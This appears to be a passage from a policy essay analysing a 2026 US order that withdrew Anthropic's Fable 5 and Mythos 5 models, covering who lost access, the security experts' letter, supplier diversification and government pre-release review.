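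Anthropic also argued that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry. It says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the department's own experts thought much better of the original safeguards than the order implied.

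A jailbreak of Fable also does not explain why the order covered Mythos, whose users already had fewer safeguards. Herrera and Nolan describe an earlier dispute, reported by The Washington Post, that may explain this. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos access, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. Officials therefore seem to have worried about who had vetted access as well as about the public tier's safeguards.

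### The experts' letter

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. It had over 40 signatories by the evening of 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and SC Media later counted 126, including at least 26 current or former security chiefs. The signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, because other models could do what Amazon had reported and Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. They wanted rules based on scientific evidence, made through a democratic process and enforced fairly.

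The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said the letter contradicted itself, because defenders lose little by switching to other models if those are nearly as good. He also pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos even before the order.

The letter is defensible if Fable was much better for defensive work in general but no better for the task in Amazon's report. However, Fable's classifiers already sent many security requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. Security teams on the public tier therefore probably lost mainly help with tasks that the classifiers allowed, such as writing secure code and installing patches. Vetted defenders lost more, because Mythos had been answering the requests that Fable would block.

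### What each group lost

| Group | Lost access to | Likely substitute | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public users | Fable 5 until 1 July | Opus 4.8 or a rival model | One company sued over disruption to its business |
| Vetted US defenders | Mythos 5, until 26 June for some | Mythos Preview | No specific case |
| Parts of the NSA | Mythos 5 | Possibly earlier versions | Possible disruption to some work |
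| Foreign allies | Both models, with a longer wait for Mythos | Opus 4.8 or a rival model | Politicians described interrupted trials |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both models, with Mythos allowed again from 26 June | Anthropic's other models | No specific case |

Legion, a legal technology company, made the most concrete complaint from a public user. SC Magazine UK reports that Legion's developers in Canada lost access, and that the company sued the government on 23 June for unlawfully disrupting its business. This is one side's claim in a lawsuit. Fable had also been on sale for only three days when it was withdrawn, so few companies could have come to depend on it.

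Vetted defenders probably lost less capability than public users. Anthropic said that the order did not affect its other models, so Glasswing partners should still have had Mythos Preview. That model had outperformed Mythos 5 on one of the UK Institute's simulated attacks. Partners could have kept searching for flaws during the two weeks without Mythos 5, though perhaps more slowly.

The NSA had pushed for controls and then lost some of its own access. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the loss could disrupt some work, although earlier versions may still have been usable. This warning does not show that any operation failed.

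Foreign allies had less influence over when they would regain access. The UK and the EU lobbied for exemptions, but the US was reportedly not going to grant Britain's request, according to *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026). Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British companies had been testing the model and hospitals had been piloting it. He did not name any of them, and any trial that began at the launch had been running for three days.

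An AI company may need its foreign employees to repair its safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) warned that the controls might deny model access to some of the researchers best able to fix the problem. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within about two weeks, and it has not said whether the ban slowed the work. The order also covered foreign employees at Anthropic's customers, so some members of a US bank's security team could have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans.

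None of these accounts describes a break-in that access to the models would have prevented, or an attack that withdrawing access stopped. The best evidence of interrupted work is Legion's lawsuit, followed by reports that some businesses had to stop in the middle of tasks. CEPA, a US think tank, concluded that the order had hurt defenders. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much.

### Depending on access that someone else can end

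Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that access to the strongest AI models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the June withdrawal showed how easily another country can take that access away. Customers normally plan for a supplier's outage or bankruptcy. Here the supplier was working normally but could not legally provide the service, and most customers had no claim under their contracts.

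The order applied to Anthropic, so customers on every cloud platform lost the model at the same time, and buying it through a second cloud company would not have helped. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend having at least two independent AI suppliers, preferably from different countries, and an open-weight model as a fallback.

A second supplier protects a customer less if it is in the same country as the first. If a customer has a 5% chance each year of losing each supplier, and the causes are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25%. If both suppliers are American and a single order could cover them, the chance could be close to 5%. Choosing a supplier from another country has its own risks, because the only other country that produces leading models is China, which could also restrict them.

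Some governments want to reduce this risk by developing their own AI. Woodward and Rogoyski think that almost no country can afford to keep up with the leading developers. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about five. They suggest cheaper forms of national capability instead:

| Capability | Approximate cost | Purpose |
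|---|---|---|
| Domestic computers that run open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Keep essential services working if foreign access ends |
| Legal control over data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest | Limit what foreign companies can see |
| Open-weight models adapted to national needs | Under $10 million per model | Cover languages and subjects that the market neglects |
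| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Judge what models can do and put them to use |

They also want governments to negotiate for access as they do for energy supplies. An agreement could include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allied defenders. Such promises have limits. Europe built its Galileo navigation satellites despite its alliance with the US, partly because the US could deny it GPS in a crisis.

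The open-weight fallback has weaknesses too. Open models still lag behind the best closed ones at writing exploits, and a large one needs expensive hardware. In July, US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which could affect American companies and allies that rely on them. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to store the weights themselves, have enough computing power to run them, and regularly practise switching over. A company that can only reach an open model through someone else's website could lose access to it as quickly as to Fable.

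Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the June order was not an aberration, even though the government reversed it within weeks, because governments tend to reuse powers once they have tried them. They also accept that most successful attacks still exploit basic security failings, so a country with little money would gain more protection from fixing those than from training a model. The episode is much better evidence that access can end overnight than that a country without access is in danger.

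### Government influence before release

The US already had a gentler way to influence releases. Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reports that the framework gives the government access up to 30 days early and disclaims any licensing requirement, but concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

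The limited release of GPT-5.6 was formally voluntary but not voluntary in practice. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it had shown the model to the government and, at the government's request, would first release it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release. The limited launch was less disruptive than a withdrawal because nobody lost a tool they were already using, but for defenders left off the list, it has the same effect as a ban until the wider release.

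When Anthropic restored Fable, it promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell officials about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for joint research. With earlier access, the testers could catch a problem, like the one Amazon found, before customers start to rely on a model. Officials might also spot a risky partner that the company missed.

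Closer cooperation with one government may leave others less informed. In September, Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 for pre-release testing, although US organisations had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The article does not establish that the US government asked for this. But in April Britain had learned about the threat largely from the Institute's own tests, and without early access the country has to rely more on what Anthropic and the US choose to share.

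Outsiders cannot easily judge how the US uses its influence. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. A company that is turned down may therefore not know whether the developer or the government made the decision, or what it could change to get access.

### Limits of the comparison

Any effect on attacks would have been very hard to detect in 19 days. Rapid7 counted about 40 newly exploited serious flaws in the second quarter of 2026, or about eight every 19 days. Chance alone could easily produce anything from three to 14, so even a 50% increase, to about 12, would not stand out.

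Anthropic disabled the models for everyone at once, so there was no control group. Both models had been out for only three days, too short a time to provide a useful baseline. Attackers and defenders could also switch to other models, so they lost access only to the newest models, not to all advanced AI. A longer withdrawal, or one that covered several companies, might do far more harm.

A better comparison is between the US partners that regained Mythos on 26 June and the partners that had to wait, including foreign members of Glasswing. If Anthropic published how many flaws each group found and fixed before, during and after the gap, researchers could estimate how much work the second group lost. They would still have to allow for differences between the groups, because the government chose which partners regained access first.
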